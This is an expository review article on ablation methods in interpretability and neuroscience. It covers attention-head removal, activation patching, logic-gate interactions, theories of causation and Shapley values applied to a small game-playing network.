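# When removing one component shows that it matters: single-component ablation in systems with interacting parts

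## What an ablation is and what it measures

An ablation is an experiment in which a researcher removes one part of a system, or replaces its signal with an uninformative value, and measures how the system's performance changes. Researchers use ablations to find which parts of a neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from data, such as a language model) produce a given behaviour. Hearing scientists do much the same with speech when they filter out a range of frequencies and count the sounds that listeners still recognise. Researchers in both fields commonly remove one part at a time and treat the drop in performance as that part's contribution. This is valid when the parts work independently. But if one part can compensate for another, or needs another to work, the drop from removing one part can greatly understate or overstate its contribution.

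In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) removed one of the 336 attention heads in a language model. An attention head is a small unit that moves information between the words of a text. Without that head, the model's accuracy on 500 grade-school maths problems fell from 60.4% to 2.6%. *The perceptual significance of high-frequency energy in the human voice* describes a hearing experiment in which the experimenter removed all sound between 800 Hz and 3.15 kHz from recordings of one woman speaking syllables. Hearing researchers had traditionally thought that this range carried nearly all the information needed to understand speech, but three listeners still identified 92% of the consonants without it.

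The two results are opposite, but the inference is the same. The model can hardly solve a problem without the head, so the head matters a great deal, while the listeners manage without the middle band, so the band matters little. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this reasoning to the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this theory, an event E depends on C if E would have happened with C and would not have happened without it.

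Mishra calls the head result preliminary and draws no conclusion from it. In the speech experiment, removing the frequencies above 3.15 kHz as well as the middle band lowered the score from 92% to 44%. With the middle band missing, the high band therefore added 48 percentage points to these listeners' scores. No one could have inferred this from the 92% score alone, or how much the middle band would help someone who cannot hear the high band.

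### Inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block holds several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head assigns a weight to each token it can draw on and writes a weighted mix of information from those tokens to that position. The other block, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms each position separately, and its units are called neurons.

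Neither block overwrites what it reads. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ

where h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ. At the end the stream holds the initial vector plus everything that every head and every MLP has written along the way. The model converts this sum into logits, one number for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's best guess at what comes next, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Many experiments track the logit difference, the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most, partly because whatever a component adds to the stream becomes,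 apart from a rescaling step, an addition to the logit difference.

An attention block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so setting one head's output to zero removes that term and leaves the other heads in the layer unchanged, as *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) explains. The outputs of later layers may change, however, because their input, the residual stream, now lacks that head's contribution.

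### Replacement values

A component is any part on which a researcher can intervene separately, such as a head, a neuron, a direction in the weights, or a frequency band. Researchers ablate a component by removing its contribution, or by substituting a value that does not carry the information of interest, and measuring the change in the model's output. The value put in its place is called the replacement value. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over some collection of texts. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, add optimal ablation, which uses the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

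Resampling is a form of activation patching, in which a component's value on one input replaces its value on another. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the component's value, and inserts it into the Colosseum run. Both prompts are in English and state where a landmark is, so the swap isolates components that deal with which landmark it is. Zero ablation would also flag components that deal with English or with stating a landmark's location.

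*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a fixed average and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the part that varies. A head that wrote the same vector on every input could therefore show a large effect under zero ablation but would show none under mean ablation, and both results would be correct.

The choice of replacement value sometimes matters little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its maths score by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with averages. But *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found that the choice can change accuracy substantially. It tested circuits, which are small sets of connections meant to sustain a behaviour while everything else is set to replacement values. With averages as replacements,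 circuits for one programming task scored 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third.

### Adding up single effects

Let N be the set of all components, and let v(S) be the system's performance when only the components in S are intact and replacement values stand in for the rest. The intact system scores v(N). The single-ablation effect of component i is

effect of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

For Mishra's head that is 60.4 − 2.6 = 57.8 points. For two components i and j, the interaction is

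I(i, j) = v(N) − v(N without i) − v(N without j) + v(N without both)

Regrouping the terms shows what this measures: the effect of removing i while j is present, minus the effect of removing i once j is already gone. Now add the two single effects and subtract the interaction. The sum of the single effects contains v(N) twice; the interaction takes one of these away and cancels both single-removal scores. What remains is the joint effect:

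v(N) − v(N without both) = effect of i + effect of j − I(i, j)

The effects of removing two components separately add up to the effect of removing both only when the interaction is zero. If the interaction is negative, the components are redundant. Each compensates for the loss of the other, so removing both has a larger effect than the sum of the single effects. A positive interaction is called synergy and means that the two components together achieve something neither achieves alone. Removing either one destroys this shared part, so the sum of the single effects counts it twice.

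Measuring the interaction between two components requires four scores. For the middle and high bands, the filtering experiment provides two of them, 92% and 44%. The missing two are the score for unfiltered speech and the score with only the high band removed. *Differential weighting of temporal envelope cues from the low-frequency region* includes scores of all these kinds, because its listeners heard Mandarin sentences with all five frequency regions, with one region removed, and with two removed.

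Single removals are popular largely because the number of possible combinations in a network quickly becomes too large to test. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Michel and colleagues removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time in 2019 and found that most contributed little. That took 144 tests per task. Testing every pair would take 10,296 tests, and testing every possible subset would take about 2 × 10^43.

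The interaction also depends on the scale of v. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and two components each add 2 to a logit difference that would otherwise be zero. The logit difference is 4 with both, 2 with either, and 0 with neither, so the interaction is zero. The corresponding probabilities of the right answer are 98.2%, 88.1% and 50%. Removing either component lowers the probability by 10.1 points and removing both lowers it by 48.2, an interaction of −28.0. The components look redundant on this scale, although each adds 2 to the logit difference whether or not the other is present.

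Mishra found some evidence, from 50 groups of 100 neurons each, that the effects of removing neurons one at a time can differ greatly from the effect of removing them together. Removing a whole group made the model worse at predicting its own reasoning text in 45 of the 50 cases, but the summed individual effects were negative in all 50, which would imply an improvement. Interaction between the neurons could explain the mismatch, and so could measurement error. The median effect of a single neuron (0.000024) was smaller than the smallest change Mishra could distinguish from rounding (0.0001), so the sum of 100 such effects is unreliable.

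### A network with three components

A component or set of components is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when a researcher removes only it. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the researcher removes everything else. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) requires a proposed circuit to pass both tests.

Suppose a network has three components that all write to the logit of the right answer. A writes 4. B reads A's output and writes half of it, which is normally 2. C writes 1 regardless of what the others do. The only other possible answer has a logit of 4.5. Ablating a component replaces its output with zero.

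| Intact components | Logit of the right answer | Right answer wins? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7 | yes |
| A, B | 6 | yes |
| A, C | 5 | yes |
| B, C | 1 | no |
| A | 4 | no |
| B | 0 | no |
| C | 1 | no |
| none | 0 | no |

A is necessary, because the logit falls to 1 without it, but it is not sufficient, because A alone reaches only 4, below the rival's 4.5. B and C are each unnecessary, but removing both loses the answer, as in an OR gate. The pair A and B passes both tests, because the network gives the answer with only that pair and fails without it. The same is true of A and C, so two different sets can each appear to be the circuit behind the same answer. These results also depend on the test conditions. If the rival were at 3.5, A would be sufficient on its own.

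The same network illustrates the difference between direct and total effects. Removing A lowers the logit from 7 to 1, a total effect of 6. Part of that loss occurs because B, without input from A, also outputs nothing. If the researcher deletes A's own 4 from the sum but keeps B's input from A at its normal value, the logit falls only to 3. The direct effect of A is therefore 4, and the other 2 passes through B. This indirect effect also produces the interaction, I(A, B) = 7 − 1 − 5 + 1 = 2. The single effects of A and B, 6 and 2, add up to 8, which exceeds their joint effect of 6 because the sum counts twice the 2 that A contributes through B.

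An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, because it changes the residual stream that all later layers read. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with rescaling only what a component contributes directly to the logits. To follow a particular route, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, which lets a replaced value reach one chosen later component and no other. In the example B adds to A's effect, but a later component can equally work against it. If B wrote more when A fell silent, the total effect would be smaller than the direct one. (Terms vary: Mueller calls the change in output after a patch an indirect effect, since the component stands between input and output.)

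### Claims of increasing strength

Researchers cite a drop in performance in support of quite different claims. From weakest to strongest:

1. The output changed when this value replaced the component's own, on these inputs.
2. The component matters on this task, more than an arbitrary component would.
3. It matters specifically for this task, and not just for the model's working in general.
4. It performs a named computation, such as copying a word from earlier in the text.

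By itself, a measured drop shows only that the output changed. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that even this conclusion holds only for the kind of prompts tested.

To show that a component matters on a task, a researcher needs to know what removing some other component would have done. In the 336-head model, removing each of three randomly chosen early heads changed accuracy by less than 5 points, so the 57.8-point fall looks unusual. In a larger model of the same family, Mishra found a head whose removal cut accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4%, but removing one of the three random heads in that model also lowered accuracy by 45.4 points. Three random heads are too few for a reliable comparison in either model. Mishra also did not check whether the models had lost the ability to reason or only the ability to produce readable answers.

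Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ran a fuller comparison on GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 heads. The model read four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang used half of the examples to pick the five heads whose individual removal had the largest effects, then measured those effects on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average for randomly drawn heads was 0.029 nats, and none of 1,000 random sets of five had as large an average effect as the chosen set. This is good evidence that the chosen heads matter on the copying task.

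It is less clear whether they matter specifically for copying. Huang found that the loss was 0.139 nats larger on copying than on an arithmetic task, but about 8% of random sets showed a gap at least as large (p = 0.078). In a rerun with more examples, the gap shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274, so Huang does not claim specificity. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports stronger evidence of specificity. Removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on maths word problems by 40.6% and on general tasks by about 1%. However, performance on plain arithmetic fell by 60.2%, more than on the word problems used to choose the heads. The heads therefore have a specific function, but "solving word problems" is probably the wrong description of it.

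Identifying what a component computes takes evidence other than ablation. Huang declines to claim that the five heads in GPT-2 small carry out the copying, and says such a claim would require activation patching, an analysis of how the heads respond to different inputs, or interventions that push the output in a predicted direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for circuits. A change in behaviour shows the effect of the chosen ablation, but it is "not yet a unique localisation". In the three-component network, for example, two different pairs pass both tests.

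## Two-input logic gates: why removing one cause can show nothing

Single ablations can mislead even in a system with only two inputs and one output. Suppose inputs A and B both start on (1), and ablating an input turns it off (0). An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are on, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is on, and an additive gate outputs half the sum of its inputs. Their outputs differ only when exactly one input is on.

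| | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with A and B on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only one on | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output with neither on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing A alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Effect of removing B alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Interaction I(A, B) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the OR gate the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the joint effect is 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1. A researcher who removed one input at a time would conclude that neither input matters, although the output comes entirely from the two of them. With the AND gate the same researcher would credit each input with the whole output, a total of 2 for an output of 1. Only in the additive gate are the single effects also shares of the output. (The Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over the orders in which the inputs could be added, is 0.5 for every input in all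 three gates.)

Real systems mix these patterns. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) reports a test on a small language model that rates how positive a sentence is. The experimenters added words to "this movie is" and split the change in the rating into redundant, synergistic and unique parts. "Horribly bad" was strongly redundant, because either word makes the sentence negative. "Not bad" was strongly synergistic, because "not" reverses the meaning of "bad". But it also had a redundant part, because the model associates both words with negative reviews.

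### Noising and denoising

Activation patching can run in two directions, and Heimersheim and Nanda show that the direction determines which gates a researcher finds. Both directions use a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which does not. Noising, which is the same procedure as resample ablation, puts a component's corrupted value into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the component's clean value was necessary to maintain it. Denoising puts the component's clean value into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, that value was sufficient to restore it.

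In the AND gate, noising A lowers the output from 1 to 0. Denoising A does nothing, because B is still corrupted. In the OR gate, noising A does nothing, because B is still clean. Denoising A raises the output from 0 to 1. So noising detects both inputs of the AND gate and neither input of the OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. In the additive gate, both procedures change the output by 0.5.

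Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives 1 − 0 = 1 for AND, 0 − 1 = −1 for OR and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the additive gate. These are the interactions in the table, because denoising A measures, in reverse, the effect of removing A when B is already gone. Patching one component in both directions can therefore show that it interacts with another component, but not which one.

Denoising is harder to interpret when one component feeds another. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron restores it, but only because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's output. Denoising the head does not restore it, because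 the corrupted prompt still lacks "Peace". Denoising experiments alone would therefore miss the head.

### Sorting the connections in GPT-2 small

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses both directions to classify the connections in a circuit. Most methods for finding circuits use noising. A typical search tests one connection at a time and permanently removes it if the output barely changes. At an OR gate, such a search removes the first connection it tests, because the other still carries the signal. It then keeps the second, because nothing is left to replace it. The order of testing therefore determines which connection ends up in the circuit. Faster methods that estimate every effect at once from gradients (the output's sensitivity to small changes) miss both connections.

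Chen and colleagues ran each search with both noising and denoising. They classified a connection as AND if it appeared only with noising, as OR if it appeared only with denoising, and as additive if it appeared with both. They applied this method to GPT-2 small on three tasks, one of which is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

The combined search found more of what the model uses. When Chen and colleagues deleted a circuit found with both directions, the model's performance fell further than when they deleted an equally large circuit found with noising alone. The circuits also varied less from run to run. With one search method and circuits of 5,000 connections, two runs of the name task disagreed on about 510 fewer connections when the search used both directions.

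They then removed one or two connections into the same receiving component. Removing one AND connection had about the same effect as removing two, while removing two additive connections had a much larger effect than removing one. Removing one OR connection changed little, but this partly follows from the classification, since a connection counted as OR only if the noising search had left it out. The components' functions, which earlier researchers had worked out for the name task, provide better support. The OR connections into a component came almost entirely from components with the same function, as one would expect of substitutes, while AND connections typically came from components with different functions.

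These results do not establish how common redundancy is in GPT-2 small. One search method found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and additive connections, while another found far more additive ones. The classification also depends on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some additive connections look like AND connections, so Chen and colleagues kept the sizes about equal. When run on their own, the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better than noising circuits did. A circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate to work, so testing whether it works cannot reveal that others are missing. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their contribution as mostly theoretical.

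### Two stones and one bottle

Philosophers have long discussed the OR gate as a problem for Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either throw would be enough to break it. If the rocks hit at the same moment, the shattering is overdetermined because both causes are active at once. If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood, Suzy's throw preempts Billy's by breaking the bottle before his rock can.

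Most people would say that in the second version Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. But *De Facto Dependence*, which tells the story with a window, points out that the two throws cannot be told apart by what would have happened without them. The window still breaks if either throw is removed, and stays intact only if both are. The simultaneous version has the same pattern, so the four scores used to calculate an interaction cannot distinguish overdetermination from preemption.

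Lewis handled preemption by looking for a chain of dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates this with two assassins. A shoots a dictator, and B holds fire on seeing A pull the trigger. The death does not depend on A taking aim, because B would have fired instead. But the death does depend on A's bullet being in the air, since by then B has given up, and the bullet being in the air depends on A taking aim. For Lewis, such a chain is enough to make A's action a cause, and no such chain leads from B's action to the death.

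This does not solve the case of Suzy and Billy. Billy has already thrown, so if Suzy's rock vanished in mid-air, the bottle would still break. Lewis thought that simultaneous overdetermination is a poor test of a theory because people have no clear intuitions about it.

In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall argues that "cause" can mean either that the effect depends on the cause or that the cause helps bring the effect about, which he calls production. Suzy's throw produces the shattering even though the bottle would have shattered without it. A single ablation measures dependence, so its result can correctly be zero for a component that helps produce the output.

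### The Halpern–Pearl test

Another approach, described in Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, tests whether the effect depends on the suspected cause while other variables are held at chosen values. It represents the situation with structural equations, which state how each variable is calculated from others. Suppose lightning strikes a forest, an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would burn the forest down. The fire does not depend on the lightning as things stand, but it does if the match is set to "not dropped".

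Joint ablation is a test of this kind. In the OR gate, removing A has no effect while B is present. If the researcher removes B first and then A, the output falls from 1 to 0. In the notation for interactions,

effect of A once B is gone = v(N without B) − v(N without both) = 1 − 0 = 1

But this test alone also makes Billy a cause in the preemption case, because once Suzy's throw is removed, whether the bottle breaks depends on Billy's. Halpern and Pearl avoid this with a more detailed model and a second condition. The model has separate variables for whether each rock hits the bottle, and Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's does not. The second condition requires, roughly, that the suspected cause still produce the effect under the chosen conditions when other variables return to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because if he throws and Suzy does not, but "Billy's rock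 hits" returns to its actual value of 0, the bottle stays whole. Joint ablation has no such condition, so it shows that a component can produce the output when another is missing, but not whether it was doing so before the ablation.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the test. The tester may change only the suspected cause and hold other variables only at their actual values. Suzy's throw passes because, with "Billy's rock hits" held at 0, the bottle survives if she does not throw. Billy's throw fails because the outcome does not depend on it, whichever variables the tester holds fixed. In the forest fire, neither the lightning nor the match is a cause by itself, because the fire still burns when one is removed and the other is held at its actual value. Together they are a cause, since they are the smallest set whose removal prevents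 the fire. If the fire had needed both, as in an AND gate, each would be a cause by itself.

Both parts of this definition correspond to experiments on a network. Finding the smallest set of components whose removal changes the output is done by joint ablation. Holding a variable at its actual value means ablating one component while keeping a later component's output at its value from the normal run.

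Suppose component B is silent while A is active but outputs 1 when A is removed. Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small behave this way, at least in part. Removing A or B alone has no effect, and removing both has an effect of 1, as in the OR gate. But if the researcher removes A and keeps B silent, the output drops to 0, which shows that A was producing it. Denoising also distinguishes the two cases. Patching B's clean value into the corrupted run restores nothing here, because B was silent in the clean run. It would restore the output if A and B had both been active in the clean run.

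Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, criticises the modified definition with a case of poisoning. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose, Julie gives him a full one, and he dies. If Julie could have given nothing, her dose is a cause by itself, because Bob would have survived on Jane's half, and Jane's dose is not part of any cause. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Bob would still have died if only one of them had acted differently, but would have survived if both had, so Jane's dose is part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's role should depend on what Julie might have done instead.

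In ablation, this problem arises when choosing a replacement value. Suppose that the output is 1 if Bob dies, and that Jane's replacement dose is zero. If Julie's replacement dose is also zero, the single effects are 0 for Jane and 1 for Julie, and the interaction is 0, so the two doses look independent. If Julie's replacement dose is one half, both single effects are 0 and the interaction is −1, so the same doses look redundant.

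Philosophers are still revising these definitions. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on Halpern's modified version but lists later alternatives. One defines a cause as a necessary member of a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the effect.

### Mueller's argument about neural networks

Mueller argues that single interventions on neural networks systematically miss redundant causes. In everyday life, two causes rarely occur at once when either alone would produce the effect. But the neurons in a layer all act at once, and some probably have similar effects. Researchers can also remove large parts of trained networks, or train smaller networks to imitate them, with little loss of performance.

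Suppose either of two neurons can push a later neuron close to its maximum activity. When both are active, ablating one has little effect, so a search that tests one neuron at a time discards both. Testing more examples of the same kind does not help, because the other neuron compensates every time. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise concludes that activity may have played a causal role even if altering it leaves a model's behaviour unchanged.

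Mueller thinks preemption is easier to detect, because an ordinary ablation finds the active component and a second round of ablations, with that component removed, finds its backup. The first step works only if the backup is imperfect. In the example above, B replaced A completely, so removing A had no effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, however, the backups known in language models restore only part of what was lost, so ablating the original component usually still has a measurable effect.

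Because researchers cannot test every combination of components, Mueller recommends using more varied data and searches that build up sets of components step by step. Mueller also recommends both ablating components when they are active and injecting high activity when they are inactive. Injecting activity can find causes that ablation misses, because in an OR gate with both inputs off, turning on either input produces the output.

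The other problem Mueller raises is that dependence does not always pass along a chain of causes. In an example from Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the survival does not depend on the boulder, since without it the hiker would have been in no danger. Similarly, in a network, A may control B, and the output may need B, but removing A may leave the output unchanged.

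When B depends on A and the output depends on B, the output is certain to depend on A if every path from A to the output runs through B and A can bring about every value B can take. Mueller expects this to be rare, because information can usually take many routes through a network. The whole residual stream at a given layer is a bottleneck of this kind, but it contains too much information to explain a behaviour on its own.

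Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. Earlier researchers had found a feature (a pattern of internal activity) that promotes the next item in a sequence. Their circuit did not explain what activated this feature, because they had selected components by their effect on the final answer. Mueller searched for whatever affected the feature itself and found a chain leading from detectors for individual numbers, through detectors for sequences of numbers, to detectors for increasing sequences. The search also returned features that respond to numbers in citations, which may reflect only the texts used in the search. Including such local causes makes a circuit more complete, but also larger and harder to interpret.

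### Objections and later evidence

Mueller argues that the causes that single ablations miss may not be a random sample. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will tend to miss those kinds. Mueller is replying to the objection that researchers can tolerate some missed causes, given how many combinations they would otherwise have to test.

Another objection is that gates are all-or-nothing, whereas effects in networks are graded, so removing a redundant component should still have a small effect. Mueller answers that the effect may be too small to notice, and that researchers usually set a threshold and discard everything below it. They could lower the threshold, but only as far as measurement error allows, and the typical neuron's effect in Mishra's experiment was already below that limit.

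Mueller also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The known cases were preemption. When several components in a network promote the same output, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. The argument therefore shows that single ablations can miss causes, but not how often they do.

Some later evidence is ambiguous. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes features in GPT-2 that each respond to a particular name. Removing one feature lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when the feature's name was the right answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. The paper infers that the model has redundant pathways, because no single feature was necessary. But an additive gate would also produce a partial effect.

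*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) provides stronger evidence of redundancy, from a language model built with units that resemble logic gates. One unit distinguishes grammatical words from content words. Removing it changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, although the model does use this distinction. The paper attributes this to many units carrying the same information, and recommends removing that information from all of them at once. It also reports that removing blocks of the network together did more damage than expected from removing them separately. These results fit redundancy, but they do not show that any one unit would have been enough, and the model's design is unusual.

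The OR connections that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small come closest to simultaneous overdetermination. Denoising finds a connection only if its clean value shifts the output, so it would miss a silent backup. Several OR connections into the same component were therefore probably all carrying the signal at once. This evidence is not conclusive, because Chen and colleagues measured changes in the model's output probabilities, and on that scale additive contributions can look redundant. A connection can also pass the test by restoring only part of the behaviour, while overdetermination requires each cause to be sufficient. GPT-2 small is not a large model by current standards, so Mueller's question about large models remains open.

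Interactions in language models can also make the effects of single ablations add up to more than the components contribute as a group. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) examines components that make language models overstate their confidence. Removing the ten most important ones together had a much larger effect than removing any one of them, but a markedly smaller effect than the sum of the ten single effects. This is the pattern of an AND gate, or of components that pass a signal along a chain.

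## A small game-playing network: single removals against combined removals

A brain region's role is harder to see than that of a logic gate's input, so a researcher who infers it from the effects of damage usually has nothing to check the inference against. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested this kind of inference on a network small enough to take apart completely. They removed its parts one at a time, then in thousands of combinations, and compared the results.

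The network plays Space Invaders, an arcade game in which the player shoots at descending aliens from the bottom of the screen. A separate program reduces each frame to six numbers. The network receives the numbers for two frames, because a single frame does not show which way the shots are moving. It has 12 input neurons with negative labels, six output neurons that each represent an action, one neuron between the inputs and outputs, and 51 connections.

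Fakhar and Hilgetag used an evolutionary algorithm to produce this wiring, mutating and recombining networks over many generations and keeping the best players. The resulting network is a weak player, averaging 337 points against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. But its score depends on both its input and its wiring, since it fell to 175 when the researchers fed the network noise and to 129 when they shuffled the strengths of its connections.

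### Removing one part at a time

Fakhar and Hilgetag removed a connection by setting its signal to zero, and removed a neuron by doing this to all its connections. Each damaged network then played 512 rounds of 16 games without relearning.

Removing input −1 or input −9 lowered the score considerably, while removing most other neurons made little difference. Removing neuron 4 or input −5 raised the score. The most damaging connection to cut was the self-loop through which neuron 0 inhibits itself. Yet removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including the self-loop, did not lower the score. A researcher who removed only whole neurons would therefore dismiss neuron 0 and miss the connection that is most damaging to cut.

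Neuroscientists call a similar pattern the Sprague effect, first described in cats. Damage to one brain region disrupts a behaviour, and damage to a second region then partly or completely restores it. After the first lesion alone, the first region appears necessary for the behaviour.

### The Shapley value

Combined removals produce thousands of scores, which Fakhar and Hilgetag reduced to one number for each component using the Shapley value. In game theory, the Shapley value divides a group's earnings fairly among its players. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* treats the components as the players and the performance v(S) as what the group S earns.

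Imagine starting with every component removed and restoring them one at a time. Each component changes the performance when it returns, by an amount that depends on which others are already back. The Shapley value of component i is the average of this change over all possible orders:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [v(P and i) − v(P)]

where n is the number of components and P is the set restored before i. Interchangeable components receive equal values, and a component that never makes a difference receives zero. The values of all components add up to the performance of the intact system minus the performance with everything removed. A single removal measures only the case in which i returns last, when everything else is already in place.

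Two components can return in only two orders, so

φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

For the three gates this gives:

- AND: ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 0.5
- OR: ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.5
- Additive: ½ (0.5 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

B has the same value in each gate. Rearranging the formula shows why the results agree:

φ(A) = effect of removing A alone − ½ I(A, B)

The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between the two components. Each input of the OR gate therefore gets a nonzero value, where single removal gives zero, and the output of the AND gate is no longer counted twice. In the earlier three-component network, the single effects were 6, 2 and 1. The Shapley values are 5, 1 and 1, which add up to the logit of 7.

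But the three gates now look identical. Someone who knows only that A and B each have a value of 0.5 cannot tell whether the system would still work without one of them. They would also need to know the single effects or the interaction.

Components with many substitutes also receive small values. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* gives the example of an orchestra, where each string player has a small value because the others can cover for a missing player, although the string section matters a great deal. If any one of ten components could do a job alone, each would have a tenth of the total value. A researcher who kept only the highest-ranked components might discard all ten.

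### What the combined removals found

Single and combined removals both showed that most neurons and connections contribute little and that the self-loop is the most important connection. The results differed for particular neurons. Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value, although it had seemed unimportant when removed alone. Input −4 had a large negative value, meaning that it lowered the score on average, whereas −5 and 4 had appeared to be the harmful neurons in single removals. Fakhar and Hilgetag traced the harm to the connection from −4 to 0, although cutting that connection alone had made no particular difference.

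This happens because input −4 excites neuron 0, which stands for "no action". In the intact network, the self-loop suppresses neuron 0, so the player takes other actions. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes overactive, and the player stops moving and shooting for long stretches. If the connection from −4 is also missing, nothing excites neuron 0 enough to cause this, and the score recovers. Evolution had added the loop to cancel a harmful input instead of removing the input.

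A simplified version, in which the network either plays normally (1) or freezes (0), reproduces the pattern:

| Self-loop | Connection from −4 to 0 | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 1 |
| removed | intact | 0 |
| intact | removed | 1 |
| removed | removed | 1 |

The single effects are 1 for the loop and 0 for the connection, and the interaction is 1 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 1. The Shapley values are therefore 1 − ½ = 0.5 for the loop and 0 − ½ = −0.5 for the connection. The two values add up to zero because the network plays as well with both parts as with neither.

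Fakhar and Hilgetag also estimated the interactions between all pairs of connections, and this pair had the strongest synergy. The interaction is positive because one part prevents the other from doing harm, not because the two achieve something together, so the word "synergy" is slightly misleading here.

The mechanism does not fully explain why neuron 0 ranks first among the neurons. Removing neuron 0 from an intact network removes both the loop and the harmful connection, which does no damage. Its high value must therefore come from combinations in which other neurons are already missing.

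The two methods measure different things, although Fakhar and Hilgetag call the single-removal results biased. Cutting the connection from −4 gains nothing while the loop works, and the single-removal results would not mislead someone who only wanted to know which single part the network can spare. The Shapley value also counts what the connection does in damaged versions of the network. Like any joint ablation, it is therefore a better guide to what a part can do than to what it is doing in the intact system.

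### Conclusions for lesion studies of brains

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that lesioning one element at a time cannot establish what each element contributes, even if researchers test every element. They extend this conclusion to double dissociation, a standard design in which damage to one region impairs only one behaviour and damage to another region impairs only a different behaviour. Researchers take this result as evidence that the regions contribute independently, but it still comes from single lesions.

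Fakhar and Hilgetag also recorded how much each removal changed the correlations between the neurons' activity. The removals that disturbed these correlations most tended to lower the score most. Both measurements came from the same single removals and would miss the same interactions, so their agreement is not independent support for the single-removal ranking. The neurons' Shapley values showed no such relationship with the changes in correlation.

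They recommend using single lesions less to map functions onto brain regions and more to test specific hypotheses, alongside other methods. They cite a study of short-term memory in mice that combined perturbations of one cortical area with a computational model. Activity in that area usually recovered from a perturbation, but it sometimes switched to a different stable pattern, and the mouse then made the wrong choice. Because nobody can yet lesion every combination of parts in a living brain, they also suggest testing combinations first in artificial networks with brain-like wiring, then checking the predictions in experiments.

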